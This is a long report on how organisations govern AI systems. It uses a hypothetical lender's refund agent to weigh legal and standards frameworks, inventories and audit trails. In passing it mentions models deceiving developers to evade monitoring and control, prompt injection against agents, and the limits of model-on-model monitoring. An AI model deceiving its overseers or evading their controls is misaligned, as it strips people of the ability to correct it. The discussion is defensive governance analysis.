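Some legislators have gone further and created duties with no close counterpart for ordinary business software. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

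These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

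SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

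Much of this has older parallels, such as the accident reports airlines file and the safety plans chemical plant operators prepare. But the duties in SB 53 begin with how a company trained a model, before anyone has chosen a use for it, whereas a business system is normally critical because of what an organisation uses it for. SB 53 also covers a kind of incident that has no equivalent in, for example, accounting software. A developer must report when a model deceives it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

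New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the law, *S. 8828*, shortens the deadline for most incident reports to 72 hours. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement that identifies its owners and names contacts. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

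Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year begin on 1 January 2028. The developer and the auditor must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts SB 315 with earlier laws that relied mainly on developers' own assessments and disclosures. An analysis for the California State Assembly had called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

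The audit requirement gives less support to distinct principles than it may seem to. Independent audit is one of the oldest tools of general accountability, and an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also required auditors to assess whether the developer had given senior staff responsibility and enough power to exercise it. The audit applies an established method, and an established demand for responsible managers, to a new subject.

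The European Union regulates more models. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

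These duties fall mainly on developers, while most organisations only use AI. The three American laws do not bind the lender, because it did not train the model behind its agent. The developer's reports would not help the lender much either, because they are about catastrophes. A developer could obey all three laws while its model misjudged one refund in ten. The European duty to inform businesses that build on a model is more useful to the lender. A separate part of the EU Act, on high-risk uses such as scoring people's creditworthiness, also puts some duties on organisations that use AI. The laws on frontier models therefore show that legislators found existing duties insufficient for the companies that make those models, but they are weak evidence that the lender needs new duties.

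### Is "AI" the right category?

Critics object that "AI" covers systems with too little in common. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", which would include both the lender's credit-scoring model and the model behind its agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, advises its examiners not to treat AI as a "separate and distinct risk category", although its model risk guidance does not cover generative models or agents. The OCC also points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

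This objection applies only to principles for "AI" as a whole, so supporters can answer it by naming the relevant property instead. A principle could cover any system whose behaviour nobody fully specified, or any model that can do far more than its owner wants from it. The American laws narrow the category more crudely, by counting computing operations. This number is a poor measure of danger, and California's legislature accepted in SB 53 that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future.

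Another objection is that special rules date quickly, which is one of the FCA's reasons for not writing them. NIST's list, for example, is less than four years old but has nothing specific on agents. A threshold of 10^26 operations may also become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. SB 53 partly addresses this problem. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes, although the legislature would still have to pass them. The underlying duty to find out what a powerful model can do before releasing it would still make sense if the threshold changed.

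### New principle or new control?

The strongest objection is that a new property of a system may require a new control without requiring a new principle. The lender can respond to each broken assumption with new controls. A firm limit on refunds and regular checks of real decisions help where nobody specified the agent's behaviour or where tests mislead. Because the agent has wide abilities, the lender can also restrict its tools and block answers on subjects other than refunds. In each case, the lender is still answering the old question of whether it had good reason to rely on the system.

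Supporters may reply that no available control is good enough for some systems. That could well be true, but general accountability already covers this case. The answer, which Khlaaf and Myers West give, is not to use a system for a purpose where the available controls are inadequate.

Two duties in the new laws are harder to turn into controls. One requires a developer to assess what a model could do, whatever its intended use, and the other requires the developer to report a model that deceives it. Both have precedents outside software. Laboratories are accountable for the pathogens they store even if they never plan to release them, and banks report staff who commit fraud. Because the duties are new for business software, there is good reason to say that the rules for a payments ledger are not enough for a frontier model. But anyone who counts every existing legal duty as "general" accountability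 can still say that nothing fundamental has changed.

A duty to assess capabilities could also matter to the lender, although present laws do not impose one on it. If the lender gave the refund agent access to its email and customer database, it would need to know what the agent could do with them as well as what the agent was for. This duty is probably the best candidate for a distinct principle covering organisations that only use AI. It would be familiar to computer security specialists, who already ask what a program could do if an attacker took control of it, but the lender would have to ask what the agent could do even without an attacker.

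## Two middle views: AI-specific controls, and rules made for staff

Many organisations do not fully accept either view. Some take the AI-specific controls view, keeping their existing principles but writing different controls for AI. Others use the staff analogy, concluding that their existing rules for employees are the best guide because agents also read messages, make judgements and pay out money. Under both views, people remain answerable for the system.

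### Two standards for managing AI

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, formally *Information technology* (2023). ISO and IEC write technical standards for most of the world's industries. The standard covers how an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI should set policy, assign responsibility, assess risks and correct mistakes, but it does not specify how a model should work.

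Little of the structure is specific to AI. ISO uses the same clause numbers, headings and core definitions in its standards for quality and information security. In each, senior managers set a policy and assign responsibilities, and staff plan for risks, keep records, carry out internal audits and fix the problems they find. If the lender already followed the information security standard, it could extend the same audits and reviews to its scoring model and refund agent. It would also have to carry out an "AI system impact assessment", a documented study of how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. Wrongly rejecting an applicant matters more in that assessment than in an ordinary security review.

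The introduction gives three reasons why AI may need more than the management of "classical IT systems". AI can make decisions automatically in ways people cannot see into or explain. Developers derive its behaviour from data instead of coding it by hand, which changes how they build and justify it. Some AI systems also keep learning while in use, so their behaviour may change after approval. These reasons do not apply equally to every system. A simple credit scorecard, for example, is easy to explain and stays the same until an analyst refits it.

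ISO/IEC therefore suggests different safeguards only where a feature of AI raises concerns that the traditional way of doing the task did not. The lender would compare the refund agent with a clerk. Clerks also make mistakes and struggle to explain some decisions, so the lender would focus on what has changed, such as the agent's speed or its vulnerability to prompt injection.

A certificate under this standard is evidence about management, not about a model's accuracy. An auditor can confirm that the lender reviewed the agent's errors without checking how many the agent still makes.

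ISO/IEC 38507 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a separate, earlier standard for boards of directors and other governing bodies, starts from general accountability. A board remains accountable for everything the organisation does and cannot delegate that accountability, so its responsibility for AI "is not new". Directors should not hold the AI itself responsible, and they can face penalties or removal if poor oversight leads to harm.

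The same standard accepts that a board's existing controls may stop working, because they rely on assumptions about the people who carry out instructions. Its example is an instruction to defer a credit repayment until after the holidays, which a human colleague would understand but an AI system could not execute correctly. The example is dated, since a current generative model would probably interpret the instruction sensibly. But it might choose the wrong holidays, or let interest build up during the delay, without asking anyone. The underlying problem is that managers leave a lot unsaid because they expect staff to ask when unsure.

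ISO/IEC also warns that learning systems can change faster than people can check them, and can bypass existing controls without anyone intending it. It mostly advises boards to do familiar things better, by learning more about AI, reviewing its use more often and strengthening risk and audit committees.

### Existing security controls, adjusted for AI

NIST has listed the ways AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, and it is also adapting its older security controls to AI. Its catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and refinements for protecting computer systems. An "overlay" selects some of these and adjusts them for a particular kind of system.

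In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI. The outline assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and uses the catalogue's standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. One control in the outline, RA-05, requires an organisation to look for security weaknesses in its systems. The overlay changes it as follows:

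| Part of RA-05 | Before | With the AI overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Required action | Monitor and scan the system for vulnerabilities | The same |
| Timing of scans | At a frequency the organisation chooses, or at random | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline that feeds it, and at intervals based on a risk assessment |
| Guidance on what to include | Ordinary IT systems | Also machine-learning frameworks, fast-changing specialised libraries and model files |

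The outline contains 11 sample controls. NIST wrote new guidance for all 11 and filled in a setting for one, but did not change the action that any of them requires. This supports the claim that existing controls can be adapted to AI. However, six of the 11 are not in the standard set for moderate harm, so an organisation that adopted the overlay would have to do more for a predictive model than for other software with the same security rating. NIST also asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that are missing from the catalogue, so it has not assumed that adapting existing ones will always be enough.

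Some of the guidance transfers easily. For example, NIST applies "least privilege" to AI agents and other software that acts under its own identity. Other parts may be hard to extend to the refund agent. NIST recommends checking incoming data for hidden system commands, much as programs guard against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. But a generative model receives the lender's instructions and the customer's message as the same kind of text, so programmers have no equally reliable way to separate them.

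The overlays also deal only with security, so the lender needs other controls for honest requests that the agent misreads.

NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. It will include overlays for generative models, single agents and groups of agents, according to NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, whose title uses the US government's new name for AI. When NIST last updated the page, in October 2026, the latest draft listed was still the January outline. The approach is therefore furthest advanced for the kind of AI most like older statistical models.

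### How the EU treats banks

The European Union's AI Act gives this view some support in law. Article 17 requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing and record-keeping. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model would have this duty, but under Article 17(4) it meets most of it by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The bank must still have a risk management system for the AI, monitor the AI after release, and have procedures for reporting serious incidents.

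Article 26(5) does something similar for organisations that use high-risk AI built by others. They must monitor how the system operates, and a financial institution meets this duty by complying with its existing governance rules.

The legislators who wrote the EU's AI Act evidently thought that a bank's general governance already provided much of what was needed. But they made this allowance for a heavily supervised industry, and a retailer that used AI to choose job applicants would not get it. Banks must still meet the Act's other requirements, including those on training data, accuracy and human oversight. The hypothetical lender would benefit only if EU financial law already imposed governance rules on it.

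Nobody yet knows how well the arrangement works. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### If every control changes

If the tests, limits, records and reviews for the refund agent all differ from those for the ledger, a critic could say that the principle the two systems share is only a slogan, and that all the substance is in the new controls.

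A general principle still has content if it can show that a new control is inadequate. For example, "No money leaves the lender without authority" rules out a refund limit that exists only in the agent's written instructions, because a customer may be able to persuade the agent to exceed it. The lender needs to know this about AI to reject the control, but it doesn't need a special rule about AI. Under the same principle, a manager also can't accept a lower standard just because an agent has replaced a clerk.

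The rule "test every critical system adequately" doesn't tell the lender whether 300 successful test requests are enough for the agent. Someone has to decide what "adequate" means when tests are only a sample, and a supporter of distinct principles could fairly call that decision a new principle. A supporter of general accountability could reply that "adequate" has always meant different things for different systems, since engineers test a bridge differently from a payroll program. This disagreement is largely about what to call a principle, but it affects who writes the details. A regulator or a security team can revise a control quickly, while changing a principle written into law usually requires legislators.

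Another weakness of the AI-specific controls view is that people who start from a catalogue of existing controls tend to miss questions it doesn't cover. For example, an organisation can apply least privilege to limit the harm an agent can do without ever finding out what the agent is capable of. The duty to assess capabilities came from people who studied frontier models, and probably no one would have arrived at it by adjusting the controls for a payments ledger.

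### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known case for the staff analogy in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. Nadella (2026) begins with an argument that supporters of distinct principles also use. Engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or settings. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

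Nadella thinks companies should treat models as "insider risks", the term security teams use for employees and contractors who could do damage because they already have access. Even a model that isn't malicious could make a serious error or fall under an attacker's control, as could any skilled employee with the same access. Companies have long managed this risk among staff by establishing each person's identity, limiting privileges, recording activity and confining people to certain areas. He wants the same controls for models, and does not conclude that companies need new principles. He also says that a supplier's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility.

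Several of his proposals closely resemble rules for staff. No model should check its own work, just as employees should not approve their own expenses. Each significant action should leave a record that the model cannot alter and a person can read. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

Other parts of the essay draw more on computer security than on personnel management. Nadella insists that the controls on a model's access and actions must sit outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Companies do not usually apply anything so strict to employees. A clerk with a refund limit of £200 may be able to pay out more, and the company relies partly on the clerk's honesty. Nadella's approach removes that reliance, so it treats the model like an employee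 whom the company has decided not to trust. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and access, so it would gain if companies took this advice, although that does not make the advice wrong.

Nadella repeated the point in November 2026 at an event held by Commonwealth Bank, an Australian bank, saying that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) responded by distinguishing capability from delegation. A bank does not let an analyst sign for payments from its treasury account merely because the analyst is brilliant. Someone else decides what the analyst may authorise and enters it in a register that auditors check. Neely thinks most companies have no such register for AI and settle both questions "with a single click".

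### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore put similar ideas into official guidance on 22 January 2026, when its government published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework builds on Singapore's earlier guidance for AI in general. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses.

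Singapore's framework for agentic AI has four steps, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. An organisation assesses the risks and limits the agent's powers, makes people accountable at critical points, applies technical controls throughout the agent's life, and gives users the information and training to use it responsibly. Most of this resembles what a manager does when taking on a new employee. The technical controls are closer to the AI-specific view, so the framework is better read as a mixture of the two views.

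The framework defines agents loosely. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes its statement that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent", although agents usually plan and act over several steps towards a user's goal. That could make it hard to decide which systems need the extra care. The lender could avoid this problem by asking what a system can do without approval, since a simple program that pays refunds also needs a limit.

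Singapore has not treated the framework as final. In October 2026 the ministry held that existing guidelines apply to the risks of agents while the government reviews its safeguards, as Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. A month later, replying to a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure, the minister Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). Identity is basic to the staff analogy because a company cannot limit or record an agent's actions if it cannot tell which agent is acting.

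### Acting within delegated authority

The staff analogy also has a legal form. In the law of agency, one party, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and is bound by what the agent does within that authority. A related rule, *respondeat superior*, makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In a 2020 article that Raji and Bashir reviewed, the legal scholar Anat Lior extends this rule to AI by analogy.

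Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent cannot be an agent in the strict legal sense. It cannot agree to serve the lender or owe it a duty of loyalty. The comparison is still useful because agency law separates what the principal allowed from what outsiders could reasonably believe it had allowed. Customers can usually assume that the person behind a shop's till may sell the goods, whatever the owner said in private. Similarly, if the lender's website invites customers to settle refunds with its AI agent and the agent promises a customer £500, a private limit of £200 might not protect the lender. The lender would have to make the limit visible to customers or prevent the agent from making such promises.

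### Staff controls that work for agents

Of the rules made for staff, limited access transfers best to AI, and it is often easier to apply to software than to people. Employees tend to collect permissions as they change roles, and managers dislike taking them away. The lender can give its agent access to one customer's account for one request and withdraw it a second later.

The lender can also apply staff spending limits to the agent, but has to design them differently. A clerk who may pay up to £200 and handles 40 requests a day cannot lose more than £8,000 in a day. If a trick for fooling the agent spread online and 5,000 people used it within an hour, the same £200 limit would allow losses of £1 million. The agent therefore also needs a cap on its total payments, with an automatic stop when it reaches the cap. The need for such a stop predates AI, since Knight Capital's trading software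 lacked one in 2012.

Separation of duties is more difficult. Companies have one employee request a payment and another approve it, partly because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 50,000 refund requests a year are fraudulent and the agent wrongly approves 5% of those, or 50. A reviewer who also misses 5%, but makes unrelated mistakes, would let through two or three of those 50. If the reviewer is a second copy of the same model with the same instructions, it could approve all 50. The lender would then have two approvals on record for each payment but little more protection than one approval gives.

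Nadella recommends using different models for this reason. That should help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share some weaknesses. He also warns that using one model to monitor another can leave a company with "nested black boxes". When a fixed rule can settle a question, such as whether the ledger shows an overpayment, ordinary software provides a more independent check than another model.

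### Where the comparison fails

Rules for staff work partly because a clerk who steals can lose a job, a reputation or even freedom, and knowing this deters many people. The lender can switch its agent off or rewrite its instructions, which may prevent a repeat, but the agent has no salary or career to lose. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), also in Raji and Bashir's review, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues more broadly that the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents that act at great speed and whose decisions are hard to interpret. Any sanction has to fall on the people and companies that built the agent or put it to work.

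AI agents also differ from staff because many can be copies of the same system. If a customer's story deceives one clerk, another may still see through it, but a message that deceives the refund agent will probably deceive every copy until someone at the lender notices. The lender gets fewer unrelated errors but is more likely to get the same error thousands of times. Copies are also easier to correct, because one correction can fix them all, whereas a company has to retrain clerks one by one.

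Managers also judge people in ways that can mislead them about models. An employee who writes a clear legal summary will almost certainly notice that a form is blank. A model's abilities are less even, so good work on difficult refund cases is weak evidence that it will handle easy ones. ISO/IEC's guidance for boards warns against attributing human characteristics to AI. Calling an agent a "digital employee" may encourage managers to give it access controls, but also to assume it has common sense.

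The difference in volume hurts supervision most. If a supervisor spent five minutes on each of the 50,000 requests, reviewing them would take about 4,200 hours a year, or between two and three full-time jobs. The lender could afford that but would lose much of the saving that led it to use an agent. A company whose agents take millions of actions could not afford to review each one, so it would have to check a sample and let software stop the most dangerous actions automatically.

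More supervisors would not fully solve the problem. Computer Weekly reported that the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singapore agency that wrote the framework, warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable. If the agent is right 99 times in 100, a supervisor who approves every decision without reading it will also be right 99 times in 100, and the approval records will not distinguish that supervisor from a careful one. The lender could test for this by adding deliberately wrong decisions to the queue and counting how many the supervisor catches.

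## Knowing which AI is in use and what it did

A supervisor can check an agent's decisions only if the organisation knows that the agent exists and keeps a record of what it did. An organisation can do one without the other. The lender might list its refund agent correctly but be unable to work out how a customer came to receive £60 in April. Or it might keep excellent records of that agent while a clerk in another office pastes customers' complaints into a chatbot that nobody has listed.

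### The established records

Organisations keep an asset inventory to know which systems exist. Each entry needs at least a name, an owner, a purpose, a supplier, the data the system uses and a note of how serious a failure would be. A configuration record adds the version of each component, the settings staff have chosen and the other systems it connects to. At Knight Capital, accurate configuration records would have shown that one of the eight servers still lacked the new code.

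Staff check a system's logs to find out what it did. A log is a dated list of events, such as logins and payments, that a program writes as it runs. An audit trail links entries from several logs so that someone can follow one transaction from request to result. For each step, it should show who or what acted, when, on whose authority, and what the affected record contained before and after. It must also be hard to alter, unlike the Post Office's branch data in Horizon.

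### Where the inventory falls behind

Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, advises companies to list every AI tool in use, including third-party applications and tools that employees have adopted without permission. He sells AI compliance services, but an IT auditor might give the same advice about any software, though it is harder to follow for AI.

Staff can open a public chatbot in a browser without buying or installing anything. A supplier can also add an AI assistant to software the lender already owns, such as an email or personnel system, in a routine update. The product's inventory entry still looks correct but no longer describes everything the product does.

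A single model can also have many uses. Suppose the lender uses one generative model to run the refund agent, summarise complaints and draft advertisements. A software inventory would list the model once, although a mistake in an advertisement draft matters much less than a wrongful payment. The lender needs an entry for each use, with its own owner and assessment of harm.

Agents that staff make for themselves are the hardest to list. A complaints clerk can describe a task in plain language and get an agent that reads her inbox, looks up accounts and drafts replies. If she deletes it after a week, an inventory the lender updates every three months will probably never include it. Some agents also start other agents to do part of a task, so the lender may have agents that no employee deliberately created.

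### Earlier tools that nobody listed

Long before AI, staff built tools without telling the IT department, mostly in spreadsheets. Many became part of important processes without anyone treating them as critical systems. In autumn 2020 Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive Covid-19 tests out of its daily figures because an old spreadsheet format had run out of rows. Later, staff signed up for cloud services on their own, a practice known as "shadow IT". IT departments learned to find these services through network traffic and expense claims, and to offer approved alternatives. The same methods will find most public chatbots, since they are also websites.

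Some of the differences between AI and older software do matter. A spreadsheet leaves a file that an auditor can open, but a clerk who asks a chatbot on her own phone whether an applicant's story sounds honest may leave the lender no record except the decision. Staff can also use a chatbot for many more purposes than a file-sharing service, so approving one does very little to determine how they will use it. An AI agent may act with all the permissions of the person who made it. Spreadsheet macros could do that too, but they followed steps that a person had written.

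These differences make a complete inventory less likely, but not unreasonable to demand. The lender can also make itself less dependent on having a complete one. If the payment system accepts orders only from registered staff and software, an unlisted agent cannot pay a refund by itself, though it could still leak customers' data or give a clerk bad advice.

### What firms and workers report

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, drew responses from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. It asked firms how well they understood the AI technologies in their operations, whether developed in-house or bought. Of the roughly 100 firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The report attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of third-party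 models.

These answers were self-assessments, and the question did not distinguish between knowing which models a firm has and knowing how they work. A bank with a complete inventory could still have reported partial understanding. Other answers are more relevant to inventories. Firms expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the three risks that would grow most over the next three years. They also expected the median number of uses per firm to rise from nine to 21. Large international banks already had a median of 49.

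The regulators ran the survey again in July 2026. It was voluntary and covered generative models and agents, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The results came out on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey with its detailed questions on agents. Among those 105 firms:

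- 80% had deployed agents, and a further 14% planned to within a year.
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.
- 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.
- Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

The last two figures support the general accountability view, because they suggest that many firms have written rules for AI but have not yet done the routine work of monitoring it.

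In the wider survey, third-party systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Firms therefore increasingly depend on suppliers for their most important systems, and about a third of respondents (34%) cited limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on using them. The regulators caution that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons with earlier years.

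None of these figures measures whether a firm's list of its AI is complete. Firms can report only the AI they know about, and those that have lost track of their AI may be less willing to fill in a long voluntary questionnaire. Actual use is therefore probably higher than the survey suggests.

Two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools, according to survey findings in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026). *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66% of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employers had banned. Both articles, from June 2026, also report that workers had given public AI tools confidential information. In October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

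The October figure does not mean that unapproved use fell over the summer, because the figures measure different behaviours, namely using a tool at all, hiding its use and using it monthly. "Unapproved" is also ambiguous, since a worker whose employer has no AI policy could reasonably answer either way. But even if the true share were half of what workers report, an inventory based only on what the lender has bought would miss a good deal of AI use.

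### An identity for each agent

A promising way to keep the inventory of agents current is to build it into the system that grants access. The lender can block any agent from its data until someone registers it, so an agent wouldn't work if staff forgot to add it. Each entry would hold a unique identifier, a responsible person's name, the agent's purpose, the data and tools it may use, and the date its access ends.

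Each agent also needs its own identity, separate from its user's. If the complaints clerk's agent uses her login, the log will record its actions as hers. If ten agents share one account, the log will show that one of them paid the refund but not which one.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that organisations have neglected machine identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses to reach other systems. They put the number at more than 80 for every human identity. They want controls on agents at least as strict as those on staff with privileged access, which is close to the staff analogy. Their figure is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because it includes kinds of service accounts and automated workflows that companies had long before agents. They also blame the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 on "a single ungoverned automated agent", but the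 cause was a faulty update to ordinary security software. Both examples suggest that companies were already losing track of what their software could do.

Their argument about combined actions is better. An agent may take several permitted steps that together produce a result nobody approved. For example, the lender might let an agent read customers' addresses, write letters and send files to an outside printing firm. No single permission looks dangerous, but the agent could send the whole customer list to the printer. A reviewer who looks at the steps one at a time will find nothing wrong, so the audit trail has to link the steps to a single task. When one agent passes work to another, the trail also has to show which agent delegated the task and what authority went with it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a governance model that records every delegation as a separate relationship that others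 can verify.

### Reconstructing one wrongful refund

Few UK financial firms have an agent like the lender's. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments, or planned to in the coming year. An agent's audit trail has to record much more than a ledger's.

Suppose that on 3 April a customer asks the refund agent to return two late fees, £60 in total, because the lender's website was down when the payments were due. The agent pays. In June an auditor finds that the website was working on both dates and the lender owed nothing. To reconstruct what happened, the auditor needs the following:

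| Record | What the log must hold | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier, exact version and settings | The agent was running the version the lender had approved |
| Instructions | The full text in force on 3 April | The agent should refund fees caused by website faults |
| Customer's message | The original text and any attachments | An ordinary complaint, with no attempt at prompt injection |
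| Retrieved documents | The text the agent received | A notice promising refunds after an outage in January |
| Tool calls | Each request to another system, and the reply | The ledger gave the correct dates, in February and March, and the agent then ordered the payment |
| Permissions | The agent's identity and its limits at the time | It could pay up to £200 without approval |
| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what they saw | Nobody, because the amount was below the limit |

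A shorter log is enough for the ledger because an engineer can reproduce a case from the input and the code version. That may not work for the agent, and the documents it reads also change. If someone replaced the January notice in May, a log that held only the file name would lead the auditor to the wrong text.

Ordinary software outside the agent should write this log, since an agent's own summary may be wrong. Storage is cheap, because a year of records would take up about 10 gigabytes, at 200 kilobytes for each of 50,000 requests. Privacy is harder, because the log would contain customers' messages and account details, and UK data protection law does not let the lender keep personal data for longer than it needs. The lender has to keep the records long enough for complaints and audits, set a limit on that period, and restrict who can read them.

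### What a complete log leaves open

The auditor can use these records to rule out wrong ledger data, a hostile message and excessive permissions. The most likely cause is that the agent applied the January notice to later fees. But the log shows only that the agent received the notice and then paid, not why it paid.

The lender can test whether the notice makes this mistake more likely by running the same request 100 times with the notice and 100 times without it. If the agent paid 60 times with the notice and twice without, the notice does make the mistake more likely, and the lender should correct or remove it. The test would not prove that the notice caused the payment on 3 April. It also requires the same model, which the supplier may have updated or withdrawn by June.

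The log may be incomplete. If a member of staff had told the customer over the phone to mention the outage, the written record would leave out that call. A wrongful refund also looks the same in the log as a correct one. The auditor found this payment by comparing it with the website's own records. Without checks of that kind, the lender could fail to notice its mistakes even if it logged them in full.

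An employee can put a general-purpose model to a new use by typing a new kind of request. Supporters of distinct principles could argue that this breaks the assumption behind inventories that somebody decides to introduce each system. This change affects what the lender should list more than whether it should keep a list. The lender can record each use that affects customers or money, and each agent that can act, instead of each product it has bought.

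The lender's audit trail similarly now has to include all the materials behind each decision, not only the version of the program. Auditors can use these records to reconstruct a decision even though a generative model often can't produce the same result again. They have never required people to repeat a decision exactly. When they examine a refund that a clerk paid, they ask for the papers the clerk saw, the record of the payment and the name of whoever approved it.

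## Trusting the data

The agent that wrongly refunded £60 had accurate data, but it probably applied a genuine notice to the wrong months. Organisations have long checked whether their data are accurate and complete. With AI, they also have to ask how the data will affect the system's behaviour.

### What supervisors expect of bank data

Banks already have a demanding standard for data, written without AI in mind. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not quickly add up their risks across subsidiaries and lines of business, so they did not know how much they stood to lose if a large borrower failed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), usually called BCBS 239. It contains 11 principles for banks and three for supervisors.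 The table shows how its main expectations would apply to the lender's ledger.

| Quality | What a bank should be able to do | A similar question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Control risk data as strictly as accounting data, and reconcile figures with their sources | Do the repayments in the ledger match the bank statements? |
| Completeness | Cover every material risk, and explain any exceptions | Does the ledger include the loans bought from another company? |
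| Lineage | Trace data from their origin to their final use | Which records produced the figure for overdue loans in the board's report? |
| Access | Let risk staff see the data they need, and keep reports confidential | Can the auditor see the original records? |

Data also need owners in the business, who make sure staff enter them correctly and keep them current. The principles apply even when a bank outsources the work. They also cover a bank's main risk models, so supervisors were applying general data standards to statistical models well before generative AI.

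### Two banks out of 31

The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives the latest count, based on data from June 2022. Of the 31 global banks that supervisors assessed, only two complied fully with every principle, and there was no principle with which all 31 complied. The previous review, in 2020, found no fully compliant banks.

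Full compliance is a strict test, and supervisors rated most banks at least "largely" compliant on most principles, meaning that only minor work remained. But progress had almost stopped. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC in which the average rating, on a scale from one to four, rose by just 0.03 between 2019 and 2022.

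The Basel Committee blamed old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, and programmes that boards had underfunded or neglected. Several banks still could not trace their data fully. Some considered themselves fully compliant while running repair programmes that would take years. Supervisors mostly sent letters or required independent reviews, and very rarely used stronger measures such as restricting payments to shareholders.

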